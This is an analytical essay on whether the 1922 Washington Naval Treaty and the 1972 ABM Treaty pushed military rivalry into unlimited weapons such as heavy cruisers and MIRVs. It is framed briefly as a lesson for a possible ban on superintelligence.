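# How rivalry moved into other weapons under the Washington Naval Treaty and the ABM Treaty, and what that implies for a ban on superintelligence

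## What the two treaties limited and what it means for rivalry to move

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, or ABM Treaty, limited the systems the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Both treaties lasted more than a decade. Historians and strategists often treat both as evidence that a limit on one weapon moves military rivalry into others. After 1922 the naval powers built large cruisers, and after 1972 the superpowers put more warheads on their missiles.

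The same worry applies to proposals to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while leaving other competition in AI open. If limits reliably redirect rivalry, the drafters of such a ban need to know where competitors would shift their effort. The historical cases can help only if the treaties' terms are described correctly, and short summaries often get them wrong. The 1922 treaty capped aircraft carriers as well as battleships, and the ABM Treaty permitted some missile defence.

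### The naval limits of 1922

The United States, Britain and Japan were heading into an expensive naval race when the Washington conference opened in November 1921. According to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the United States was building seven battleships and six battlecruisers, Britain was building four ships of the Hood class, and Japan had just launched the Mutsu, the largest battleship in the world. Cost was a major reason they negotiated. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar arms agreements, describes a Britain drained by war and a Japan without the resources to keep up. The United States could have outbuilt them both, but neither its leaders nor its public wanted to pay for it.

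The negotiators measured ships by standard tonnage, the weight of a ship complete and armed but without fuel or reserve feed water for its boilers. They defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches in calibre. The limits below come from the official British printing, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924).

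| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, total tons | 525,000 | 135,000 | No limit |
| British Empire, total tons | 525,000 | 135,000 | No limit |
| Japan, total tons | 315,000 | 81,000 | No limit |
| France, total tons | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit |
| Italy, total tons | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit |
| Largest single ship, tons | 35,000 | 27,000, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 10,000 |
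| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |
| New construction | None for ten years from 12 November 1921, with exceptions | Allowed within the total | Allowed |

The ten-year stop on new capital ships became known as the building holiday. Britain could still build two ships of 35,000 tons, the United States could finish two it had already begun, and France and Italy could lay down new ships from 1927. The treaty also restricted rebuilding old battleships into better ones, which was an obvious way round the holiday. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship it kept, but only for protection against aircraft and submarines. With narrow exceptions, it could not change the side armour or the main guns.

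The treaty limited the size of each smaller warship but not how many a navy could have. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that this category included cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons, and any heavier cruiser counted as a capital ship and fell under the building holiday. The treaty also defined aircraft carriers as ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count against a navy's carrier total.

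When the powers deposited their ratifications in August 1923, the French representative declared that the ratios for capital ships and carriers could not extend to any other class of ship. The signatories also agreed to hold a conference about eight years after the treaty took effect, to consider what changes new technical and scientific developments might require. The treaty would run until at least the end of 1936.

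### The two agreements of 1972

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which had no expiry date, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT.

An ABM system consists of interceptors, launchers and radars meant to destroy incoming strategic missiles or their warheads. In Article I of the treaty, each side agreed not to defend its whole territory or lay the base for such a defence (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Each side could defend an individual region only where Article III allowed, which limited it to two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. A July 1974 protocol cut this to one site and 100 interceptors per side.

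The treaty also barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, since any of these might grow into a nationwide defence, according to *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a 1985 chapter from the National Academies Press. The United States completed one permitted installation, at Grand Forks in North Dakota, but had shut it down by 1975 because officials saw little military use in a single site. Both sides continued their research. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

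The Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The United States could also increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if each dismantled older launchers to make room. The agreement did not cover bombers. It also set no limit on warheads, so either side could replace a missile's single warhead with several, each aimed at its own target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs).

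The talks produced two documents because of an argument about effort moving from one kind of weapon to another. The Soviet Union proposed limiting missile defences first and leaving offensive missiles for later. The Americans refused, because unrestricted growth in offensive missiles would have defeated the purpose of the talks. The two sides ended the deadlock by compromising on a permanent treaty on defences and a temporary freeze on launchers.

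The two 1972 agreements, one freezing missile launchers and the other limiting missile defences, should affect other weapons differently, though people often treat them as one case. Under a freeze on launchers, a state that wants more striking power can still put more warheads on each launcher. A limit on defences should reduce the demand for warheads, because it removes one reason for wanting more. The parties wrote in the ABM Treaty's preamble that limits on missile defence would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" ("The World and Japan" Database, 1972). If the superpowers kept adding warheads after 1972, the ABM Treaty is therefore, on its face, an unlikely cause.

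### Why a weak defence looked dangerous

Many people find the preamble's reasoning backwards at first, because defenses seem less threatening than offensive weapons. It starts from what Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, began in 1964 to call "assured destruction". Each side refrains from attacking if it is certain that the other could still inflict unbearable damage in return. Peace then depends on the missiles that survive a first strike, and there may be few of them.

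The missile defences of the period worked best against small numbers of warheads. According to the National Academies Press chapter, the US Army's Nike-Zeus interceptor could destroy one warhead, or a few arriving slowly, but could not handle a massive attack. President Eisenhower declined to put it into production for that reason.

Such a system could still cause alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and its rival has 100 interceptors that each hit their target half the time. If the country launches everything, the interceptors stop about 50 warheads and 950 arrive, so the defence is close to useless. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 950 of the missiles on the ground, only 50 are left to retaliate. The rival can then fire two interceptors at each warhead. One warhead in four gets past both, so about 12 arrive instead of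 the 50 that would have arrived without the interceptors.

So the same 100 interceptors reduce a full attack by 5 per cent and a retaliation by 75 per cent. They help their owner most if it strikes first, which gives it more reason to do so in a crisis. The other country, knowing this, has more reason to launch before it loses its missiles.

The other country also has a reason to build. To land 50 warheads after a first strike, it now needs 100 surviving missiles, and if the rival can still destroy 95 per cent of its force, it must start with 2,000 missiles instead of 1,000. Critics of missile defence in the 1960s added that an attacker could overcome a defence with extra warheads or decoys that cost much less than the defence did. McNamara argued in 1966 that the best answer to Soviet defences was to fit American missiles with MIRVs.

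Some supporters of the American programme argued that the Soviet Union could not afford the race that McNamara predicted, or would lose it. The Nixon administration's version of the system, Safeguard, was instead meant chiefly to protect American missile silos. Defending silos allows more missiles to survive a first strike, which in the example above makes retaliation stronger. This is a good objection to the claim that all missile defence is destabilizing. Opponents replied that Safeguard depended on a few large radars that an attacker could easily destroy. The administration won approval for the first phase in August 1969 by 51 votes to 50.

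Many of the critics also doubted that any of these systems would work in a real war. They still feared them, arguing that neither side could be sure the systems would fail. A planner who has to guarantee retaliation cannot count on the other side's interceptors failing, and so orders more missiles whether or not they would work.

### Three explanations for growth in an unlimited weapon

If a treaty limits one weapon and states then build a great deal of another, at least three things could be happening, and a single programme may show more than one of them.

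The treaty may have caused states to shift effort from the limited weapon to the other one. This is displacement of rivalry in the strict sense, and it should be visible in budgets. If spending on the limited weapon falls, spending on the other rises, and the total stays about the same, effort has probably moved. If the total also falls, the treaty may simply have saved money, which was one of its stated aims in 1922. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, points out that American naval spending after the Washington Treaty fell to one-sixth of its 1918 level, and that from 1923 to 1932 Congress authorized fewer ships than the treaties allowed. The comparison with 1918 exaggerates the treaty's effect, since that was a year of war. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that money withheld from battleships went into other weapons.

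Budgets can also help with the harder question of what a navy would have bought without a treaty. Hoffman looks at what admirals requested as well as what they received. Requests are an imperfect guide, since officers ask for what they think they can get, but they are closer to the officers' preferences than the fleet they ended up with.

A limit can also change a weapon's design without moving any effort into that weapon. For example, a navy that would have built ten 7,000-ton cruisers without a treaty might build ten 10,000-ton cruisers under a treaty that sets the ceiling at 10,000 tons, because its rivals are likely to build up to the ceiling. The treaty has changed the ships, and may have made them costlier, but the navy would have competed in cruisers anyway. If navies that had been designing to other sizes start building ships just under a treaty limit, that is strong evidence that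 the limit determined the design, but much weaker evidence that the treaty determined how many ships they built.

The remaining possibility is continuation, meaning growth that was already under way and would have happened without the limit. If a programme had a design, a budget and a sponsor before negotiators agreed on the limit, the limit cannot have created it. American MIRVs are an obvious candidate for continuation because they were under development by 1966, six years before the 1972 agreements.

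Whether a programme began before or after a treaty proves less than it seems to, however. A programme can predate a treaty and still grow faster because of it, so its pace before and after the treaty should be compared. Governments also anticipate limits. One that expects a cap on battleships may start building cruisers a year early, which would make displacement of rivalry look like continuation. No single test is enough, so a convincing case for displacement must show that money moved at a time and on a scale that earlier plans do not explain.

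### Hedley Bull's warning

The best-known comparison between the naval treaties and nuclear arms control is Hedley Bull's *Strategic Arms Limitation: The Precedent of the Washington and London Naval Treaties*, published in 1971 during the SALT negotiations. Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, had run the British Foreign Office's research unit on arms control before taking a chair at the Australian National University. He had some sympathy with the negotiators' aims. His colleague Robert O'Neill recalls in Bell and Thatcher's *Remembering Hedley* (2008) that Bull favoured agreements of limited scope and opposed missile defence, because he thought an effective defence would make nuclear war more rational and so more likely.

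Bull claimed that the limits of 1922 had "channelled competition" into cruisers, destroyers and submarines. He wrote that every signatory was laying down cruisers of the maximum size within two years, and that by 1927–29 the contest in cruisers was causing serious friction between Britain and the United States. Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, summarizes the lesson Bull drew for his own day, which was that something similar could happen if Washington and Moscow limited only nuclear weapons of intercontinental range.

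May's summary lists aircraft carriers and submarines as the weapons that the naval limits stimulated, while Bull lists cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Bull's list fits the treaty better, because those were the ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty capped carriers separately, so any growth in them needs a different explanation.

Bull's evidence also doesn't fully support the word "channelled". Navies built cruisers of the maximum size, which shows that the limit shaped the design, and the cruisers caused friction, which shows that rivalry survived the treaty. But neither fact establishes how many cruisers the same navies would have built without the treaty, which we would need to know to tell whether it moved rivalry into cruisers.

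The strategist Colin Gray quoted Bull's passage in *The Urge to Compete* (1974), an article on why states race in armaments, and applied it to the SALT agreements, which were reached after Bull wrote. Gray conceded that data on the consequences were still missing, but thought that the available evidence, together with the history, suggested that the agreements had encouraged a race in technology. He also cited "assurances" recorded in the Senate hearings of 1972, which included maximizing strategic capabilities within the constraints of the two agreements and keeping up vigorous research and development. These assurances are stronger evidence than the naval analogy because they show that American officials planned to press ahead wherever the agreements left room, though they do not show that the planned programmes were new.

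The claim has since become something like a rule. The analyst Matthew Costlow, drawing lessons from the Washington conference, writes that arms control agreements typically shift competition into uncontrolled areas rather than end it. Three years before Bull's paper, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study had been more cautious about drawing rules from the period. It concluded that the agreements between the wars could provide a precedent for almost any sophisticated argument, and May's account of their reputation supports this. Commentators took the Washington conference as proof that boldness works in the 1920s, as an example of wishful thinking in the 1930s, and as a reason to insist on strict enforcement in the early Cold War.

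## Heavy cruisers built up to the Washington limit, 1922–1930

Cruisers are the main evidence for Bull's claim that the Washington Treaty channelled competition into other ships. They were fast, medium-sized warships. Some scouted for the battle fleet and kept torpedo craft away from it, while others worked far from home, attacking enemy merchant ships or protecting friendly ones. The treaty did not limit their number, and in the 1920s all five signatories began building heavy cruisers. These were larger and carried 8-inch guns, and most had a standard displacement close to 10,000 tons.

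### How a ceiling became the usual size

At the end of the First World War, most cruisers displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns, according to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982). Britain's Hawkins class was about twice that size. The first ship, which the Admiralty ordered in December 1915, displaced 9,750 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns. The United States was preparing to build ships as large.

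The treaty's limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was just above the tonnage and gun size of the Hawkins class. The usual explanation is that Britain would not accept a limit that its newest cruisers exceeded. This is plausible because an 8,000-ton limit would have made the Hawkins class count as capital ships and use up part of Britain's battleship allowance. The Americans also had little reason to ask for a lower limit. They argued in later talks that a navy with few overseas bases needs large ships to cover long distances.

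Nobody at the conference seems to have expected a race in ships of this size. Hall points out that navies were not yet competing in cruisers and destroyers, because most had more of them left over from the war than they could easily man. When newspapers reported the terms in January 1922, one Press Association cable report carried the headline *Cruiser Maximum*.

Navies usually built cruisers to the maximum size because a cruiser sent to hunt other cruisers had to be able to beat them. An 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles, while a 6-inch gun fired a 100-pound shell about 10 miles. A cruiser also served for 16 years or more, so a navy that built a 7,000-ton ship had to expect it to face 10,000-ton rivals for most of its life. Before 1922 admirals could only guess how large those rivals would be, but after that they could plan for the treaty maximum.

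The table shows the main classes that resulted, with the tonnages their navies declared.

| Power | Class | Ships | Standard tonnage | Main guns | First ship laid down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | County | 13 | 10,000 | Eight 8-inch | 1924 |
| British Empire | York | 2 | 8,400 | Six 8-inch | 1927 |
| United States | Pensacola | 2 | 9,100 | Ten 8-inch | 1926 |
| United States | Northampton | 6 | About 9,000 | Nine 8-inch | 1928 |
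| United States | Ships of the 1929 act | 15 | Up to 10,000 | 8-inch | Authorized 1929 |
| Japan | Furutaka, with the similar Aoba | 4 | 7,100 | Six 8-inch | 1922 |
| Japan | Myoko | 4 | 10,000 | Ten 8-inch | 1924 |
| Japan | Takao | 4 | 10,000 | Ten 8-inch | 1927 |
| France | Duquesne | 2 | 10,000 | Eight 8-inch | 1924 |
| Italy | Trento | 2 | 10,000 | Eight 8-inch | 1925 |

Japan laid down the Furutaka class in 1922, too early for the treaty to have had much influence on the design, with 7,100 tons and six guns. Two years later, with the limit known, it moved to 10,000 tons and ten guns. This supports the claim in an article from StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, that "the ceiling had become the floor." The claim is slightly overstated, since the York class was well under the limit.

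The United Press Association's *Smaller Cruisers*, a news report of February 1936, claimed that the Admiralty had always considered 10,000 tons excessive for a cruiser, and that a limit of 8,000 tons with 6-inch guns might save £300,000 a ship. Britain was negotiating for smaller cruisers by then, so the Admiralty had a reason to say it had always held this view. If the claim is right, Britain led the way in building 10,000-ton cruisers in the mid-1920s even though its Admiralty thought they were too large.

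The limit also kept cruisers from growing further. Hall thinks large cruisers were on the way to becoming as big as battleships, because each navy wanted to outgun the others. Without a treaty, navies might have built fewer cruisers of 10,000 tons and some of 15,000.

### What fits into 10,000 tons

A designer had to fit a hull, engines, guns, ammunition and armour into the treaty weight. Speed came first, because a cruiser could not survive a fight with a battleship and had to be able to escape one. But high speed required heavy engines. The Hawkins class needed 60,000 horsepower to reach about 30 knots, while the American Pensacola class, a ship of similar size, reached 32.5 knots with 107,000 horsepower. The comparison is rough because the hulls differed, but an 8 per cent gain in speed took nearly 80 per cent more power.

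Guns came next, since no navy wanted its cruisers to have fewer or smaller guns than its rivals' had, and armour got whatever weight was left. The Pensacola class had 2.5 to 4 inches of armour on its sides, less than 2 inches on its decks and at most 2.5 inches on its gun turrets. This could keep out a destroyer's shells but not those of another heavy cruiser, so the early ships could do each other great damage.

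Range took up less of the tonnage limit, because standard tonnage excluded fuel. If a navy gave a ship large tanks, only the extra hull around them counted. This suited the Americans, who had to plan for a war across the Pacific. They were also cautious about the limit, and the Pensacola class came out 900 tons under it, weight they could have used for armour.

Japan, by contrast, declared the Myoko and Takao classes at 10,000 tons, but Hall reports that they displaced some 3,000 tons more. Italy's Trento class also exceeded the limit, by a few hundred tons. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect another navy's ships, so the signatories had to rely on each other's figures. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who judged that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design, with ships that were faster, longer-ranged and more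 heavily gunned than the American ones. Some of that lead probably came from the extra weight.

Hall doubts that any of these ships were worth building. Their designers planned for gunnery duels, but few took place in the Second World War.

### The Geneva conference of 1927

By 1926 Britain was well ahead in new large cruisers. Hall takes these figures from *Brassey's Naval Annual*.

| | All cruisers, built and building | Their total tonnage | 10,000-ton ships building | 10,000-ton ships authorized or projected |
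|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

President Calvin Coolidge did not want to spend money catching up. Congress had authorized eight large cruisers in 1924, but he left the money for the last three out of his budget for 1927. Congress restored the money, and in February 1927 supporters of a bigger navy tried to authorize ten more cruisers. That month Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference on the ships the treaty had left unlimited. France and Italy declined. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva on 20 June.

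The British wanted 70 cruisers. The Admiralty allowed five for every three battleships, which gave 25 to accompany the fleet, and added 45 to protect trade. At any moment about 12 of those 45 would be refitting or refuelling, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of shipping routes, or roughly one every 2,500 miles. By the same method it calculated that the United States needed 47 cruisers and Japan 21. To make 70 ships affordable, Britain proposed that only a fixed number be of the 10,000-ton type and that the rest be smaller, with 6-inch guns.

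The Americans wanted a single limit on total cruiser tonnage, equal for both countries, which each navy could divide as it liked. They suggested 250,000 to 300,000 tons. Their naval adviser, Admiral Hilary Jones, later went up to 400,000 but insisted on the right to build 25 ships of 10,000 tons. If Britain had matched those 25 within the same total, it would have had 150,000 tons left for the other 45 of its 70 cruisers, or about 3,300 tons each. British estimates for all 70 ran from 462,000 to 596,000 tons. Frank Kellogg, the American Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that accepting such figures would make the American government a laughing stock.

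The British and the Americans each had a reasonable argument. The British pointed out that navies would put 8-inch guns on every new cruiser if they were allowed to, and would spend far more as a result. Five years of building under the Washington limit supported the British view. But between 1922 and 1927 Britain had laid down fourteen cruisers with 8-inch guns, thirteen of 10,000 tons and one of 8,300. Hall thinks the Americans were understandably suspicious of Britain, which had built so many large cruisers and now wanted everyone to build small ones.

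In July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that would have allowed Britain 12 large cruisers and Japan eight, within a combined total for cruisers and destroyers. They thought the Americans might accept it. Earl Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, objected that it left too few small ships and ruled out equality with the United States in every class. The Cabinet called its delegates home, then sent them back with harder terms.

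The Americans calculated that the last British offer came to at least 426,000 tons of cruisers, not far above Jones's 400,000, although Britain also wanted to keep some over-age ships outside the total. The Americans would not accept a 6-inch gun limit on the smaller cruisers, and the British would not sign without some safeguard against new ships with 8-inch guns. Allen Dulles, a delegate, suggested letting any power reopen the treaty if it felt threatened by another's building. Viscount Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, wanted to accept an amended version. The Cabinet refused, the conference ended on 4 August, and Cecil resigned.

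Hall blames poor preparation as well as the dispute itself, since each navy had drawn up its demands without finding out what the other could accept. An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute adds that neither Coolidge nor the British Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, put much of his prestige behind the talks.

### The American cruiser act of 1929

The failure strengthened the Americans who wanted a bigger navy. The chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee introduced a bill for 71 ships, including 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons, costing $740 million. After protests over the expense, the House cut the bill to 15 cruisers and one aircraft carrier for $275 million and passed it in March 1928. Churches and peace societies then delayed it in the Senate.

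A private agreement between Britain and France helped the cruiser bill pass. In the summer of 1928 the two governments agreed to support limits on large submarines and on cruisers with 8-inch guns, but not on smaller cruisers. This would have restricted the ships the United States wanted and left Britain free to build the ones it wanted. The plan leaked to William Randolph Hearst's *New York American* in September, and Coolidge, who had spent years trying to hold down naval spending, was soon urging the Senate to pass the bill. The Senate passed it on 5 February 1929, by 68 votes to 12, and he signed it that month.

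Hall believes Britain and the United States were then close to a cruiser race that would have taken both fleets well beyond the levels they accepted at London in 1930, when they finally capped the number of heavy cruisers.

### Did the treaty move effort into cruisers?

The case that the treaty shaped the ships is strong. Hall calls the heavy cruiser a design determined almost entirely by the treaty limits. Stephen Roskill, the standard historian of British naval policy between the wars, concluded that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of one important class". Costlow quotes this to show that the treaty shifted competition into cruisers, but Roskill was describing the ships' size and armament. Like Bull's evidence, the quotation doesn't explain how many were built.

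British budgets show little sign that money moved into other weapons. The navy spent £334 million in the last year of the war. Its estimates then fell to £157 million for 1919–20 and £84 million for each of the next two years. Most of this fall came before the treaty and resulted from demobilization and Treasury cuts. But the Admiralty wanted to spend more. In 1920 it asked for eight new capital ships over two years, at a cost of £84 million, and the 1921–22 estimates included £2.5 million to begin preparing for four of them. The treaty stopped most of that programme, though Britain could still build two battleships.

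Cruiser orders through the 1920s were too few to keep British naval shipbuilders in work. Hall records that some yards closed, others turned almost entirely to merchant ships, and the makers of guns and armour merged into a single supplier. American naval spending also fell steeply from its wartime level, as Hoffman's figures showed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians now generally agree that the interwar treaties reduced defence spending.

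Heavy cruisers were much cheaper than battleships. Britain's eight planned capital ships would have cost about £10.5 million each. The ships in the American act of 1929 averaged about £3.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, including an aircraft carrier that cost more than a cruiser. Prices fell during the 1920s, which exaggerates the difference, but even allowing for that, a capital ship cost at least twice as much as a heavy cruiser.

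The tonnage figures support the same conclusion. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The 31 large cruisers that the three navies had building or planned in 1926 came to about 310,000 tons, little more than a sixth of that total. Many of the scrapped battleships were old and would have gone soon anyway, so this comparison also makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Even so, Krepon's figures are hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the building holiday was "a fiction" because competition had moved into heavy cruisers and submarines.

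A larger battleship race was at least possible. Before the conference, the US Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers, proposed building until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The treaty limited each fleet to 525,000 tons. The 23 large cruisers that Congress authorized between 1924 and 1929 came to at most 230,000 tons, less than half the difference. But Congress probably would not have paid for the General Board's fleet, so part of the tonnage saved was in planned ships that might never have been built.

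Some of the cruiser building would have happened without a treaty. The Hawkins class shows that the move towards larger cruisers had begun by 1915. The United States built no cruisers during the war and was short of modern ones. At Washington, Beatty had argued that Britain's need for cruisers depended on its trade and colonies and had little to do with how many cruisers other navies had. The Admiralty's formula suggests that limiting battleships reduced the need for cruisers. It called for five cruisers for every three battleships, so the 30 capital ships that Britain had once expected to have in service in 1923–24 would have required 50 fleet cruisers. In 1927 the Admiralty asked for 25. The formula was a bargaining position and is therefore weak evidence, but it does show that cruisers were partly a complement to battleships as well as a substitute for them.

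The American programme is harder to classify. Hall argues that once the treaty had limited capital ships and carriers, the United States could challenge Britain only with smaller ships, above all cruisers. In 1925 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended 10,000-ton cruisers, along with longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation and modernized battleships. But the U.S. Naval Institute essay explains that he wanted them to make up for the loss of forward bases in the Pacific, which the treaty had barred the United States from fortifying. Congress at first funded only two of the eight cruisers it had authorized. The large programme came seven years after the treaty, following a quarrel with Britain over cruisers. If the treaty redirected American effort, it did so slowly, and British diplomacy contributed a good deal to the change.

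The treaty may even have slowed cruiser building for a time. Governments expected another conference to limit cruisers too, and saw little point in paying for ships they might soon have to scrap. Britain cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and again in 1929, hoping others would make reductions. Costlow says Congress was also reluctant to fund warships because further agreements might limit them. This is in tension with his claim that the treaty pushed competition into the ships it left free. If both are true, the treaty both encouraged and discouraged cruiser building, and which effect was stronger would depend on the country and the year.

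Japan provides the best evidence that rivalry moved into other weapons. Asada writes that the Japanese navy intended heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for battleships, a purpose Roskill does not state. Japan had accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and many of its officers resented it. By 1930 Japan was the only power at or near the London treaty's levels for every class of smaller ship, while Britain and the United States were well below theirs.

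Even here the treaty was not the only cause. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921 to pay for a planned fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that the country had no chance of completing the fleet and that he wanted an opportunity to drop the plan. Japan's heavy cruisers were substitutes for battleships that it probably could not have afforded, so its navy would have had reason to look for cheaper ships even if Japan had not signed.

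## Aircraft carriers, which the Washington Treaty also limited

Ernest May lists aircraft carriers among the weapons that the naval limits stimulated, although the Washington Treaty capped them too. The negotiators set the totals for capital ships below the fleets that Britain, the United States and Japan had built or begun, so those countries had to scrap many ships. But they left room for growth in carriers by setting those totals well above what any country had. The United States was allowed 135,000 tons. Its only carrier was the Langley, a converted coal ship that entered service six weeks after the delegates signed. The Langley was 14,000 tons, about a tenth of the quota, according to a list compiled by Wm. Robert Johnston.

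The negotiators also treated carriers as a young technology. A navy normally could not replace a carrier or capital ship until it was 20 years old. But the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), classed every carrier that existed or was under construction in November 1921 as "experimental" and let its owner replace it at any age. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, carriers needed separate rules because they were clearly going to outgrow the 10,000-ton limit for smaller warships, and without a limit on their guns a navy could have built a battleship with a flight deck and called it a carrier.

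### Turning condemned hulls into carriers

Article IX allowed each navy two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and, "in order to effect economy", let it convert them from two ships that it would otherwise have to scrap. A history published by the U.S. Navy says that the battleship limits encouraged such conversions, and calls this a perhaps unintended consequence. But the conversions themselves were certainly intended, since the treaty made them the only exception to its ban on turning condemned ships back into warships.

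The United States used the exception for the Lexington and the Saratoga, two of the six battlecruisers it had under construction in 1921. Both entered service as carriers at the end of 1927. The navy counted them at 33,000 tons each, but Johnston lists them at 36,000. The difference equals the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection, although the allowance was meant for rebuilding existing ships. Alvey (2023), in *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact*, reports that each ship cost more than $40 million, over twice what Congress had first authorized. By comparison, the sixteen ships in the American cruiser act of 1929 were supposed to average about $17 million.

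Japan chose two unfinished battlecruisers, the Akagi and the Amagi, to convert into aircraft carriers. The earthquake of September 1923 wrecked the Amagi in its dockyard, so the navy converted an unfinished battleship, the Kaga, instead. According to Naval Aviation News, a US Navy magazine, the Akagi weighed more than 30,000 tons and could reach 31 knots.

Britain converted the Courageous and the Glorious, two fast, thinly armoured ships from the First World War with four 15-inch guns each, into aircraft carriers. They were not on the treaty's list of capital ships that Britain could keep, and guns that large made it hard to class them as anything else. Shipyards removed the gun turrets, added a two-storey hangar topped by a flight deck, and moved the funnel and bridge to the starboard side to leave the deck clear. The ships rejoined the fleet in 1928 and 1930, at about 22,500 tons each.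 The Admiralty had begun converting the Furious, a ship of similar design, during the war, so it might well have converted these two without a treaty.

The conversion clause had even less to do with France's Béarn. France began the ship as a battleship in 1914, left it unfinished during the war, and put it into service as a carrier of about 22,000 tons in 1927. The treaty required only the United States, the British Empire and Japan to scrap surplus capital ships. France did have to abandon its battleship programme, but the war had already halted work on this ship.

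The American and Japanese ships are therefore the best evidence that the treaty led navies to add carriers to their fleets. Without it, the two navies would have finished those hulls as battlecruisers and battleships, or cancelled them for lack of money. Congress would probably not have paid for two 33,000-ton carriers from scratch in the 1920s, given how it treated the navy's next request.

### Dividing the American quota

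The Lexington and the Saratoga used 66,000 of the 135,000 tons, leaving 69,000. With this the navy could have built two ships of the maximum ordinary size, 27,000 tons, and a small one of 15,000 tons, or three ships of 23,000 tons. In 1927 the General Board, which set the requirements for new ships, instead recommended five ships of 13,800 tons, one a year, which would also use the whole quota.

Several officers had argued for small carriers for reasons other than the treaty, according to Scot MacDonald's 1962 Naval Aviation News article *Carriers from the Keel*. Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, believed that small carriers could keep more aircraft flying than the same tonnage in large ones. The commander of the US fleet complained in 1927 that his battleships had no carrier with them where their gun-spotting planes could land. Another officer suggested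 using small carriers to hunt submarines and attack shore bases. But these arguments don't explain the odd figure of 13,800 tons, which came from dividing up the carrier tonnage the navy had left under the treaty.

Coolidge approved the five-ship plan on the last day of 1927. Congress authorized one ship, the Ranger, in the February 1929 act that also provided for the fifteen cruisers. The Ranger was the first American ship designed as a carrier from the start. The navy asked for the sister ships in later years but did not get them.

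The small size limited what the designers could include. The General Board's original plan gave the Ranger a speed of 29.4 knots. By May 1931, four months before the shipyard laid the keel, an internal memorandum already listed what later carriers should have instead: a speed of 32.5 knots, better subdivision of the hull against torpedoes, and a protective deck over the machinery, magazines and fuel tanks. The Ranger had these shortcomings partly because the General Board had settled on the small carrier before the Lexington and the Saratoga entered service, so it could not learn from them.

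Some of the Ranger's other weaknesses came from a shortage of money, not from the treaty's tonnage limits. When the navy opened the shipyards' bids in September 1930, the lowest was about $2.2 million over the cost limit, so the bureaus responsible for the design made cuts. They dropped the catapults and an extra aircraft lift, reduced the ammunition storage and the gear that stops landing aircraft, and replaced torpedo planes with bombers to avoid buying torpedoes. The navy also gave up moving the workshops forward, although officers on the Saratoga had warned that precision work was impossible in workshops near the stern at 22 knots or more.

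The finished Ranger weighed 14,500 tons, 700 more than planned, and could operate 75 aircraft. Before it was launched in 1933, the General Board had decided that an effective carrier needed at least 20,000 tons. The next two, the Yorktown and the Enterprise, weighed 19,800 tons each. That left about 14,900 tons of the navy's quota, so it built the Wasp at 14,700. The Wasp shows the effect of the quota more clearly than the Ranger does, because by then the navy wanted larger carriers but built another small one to use the remaining tonnage.

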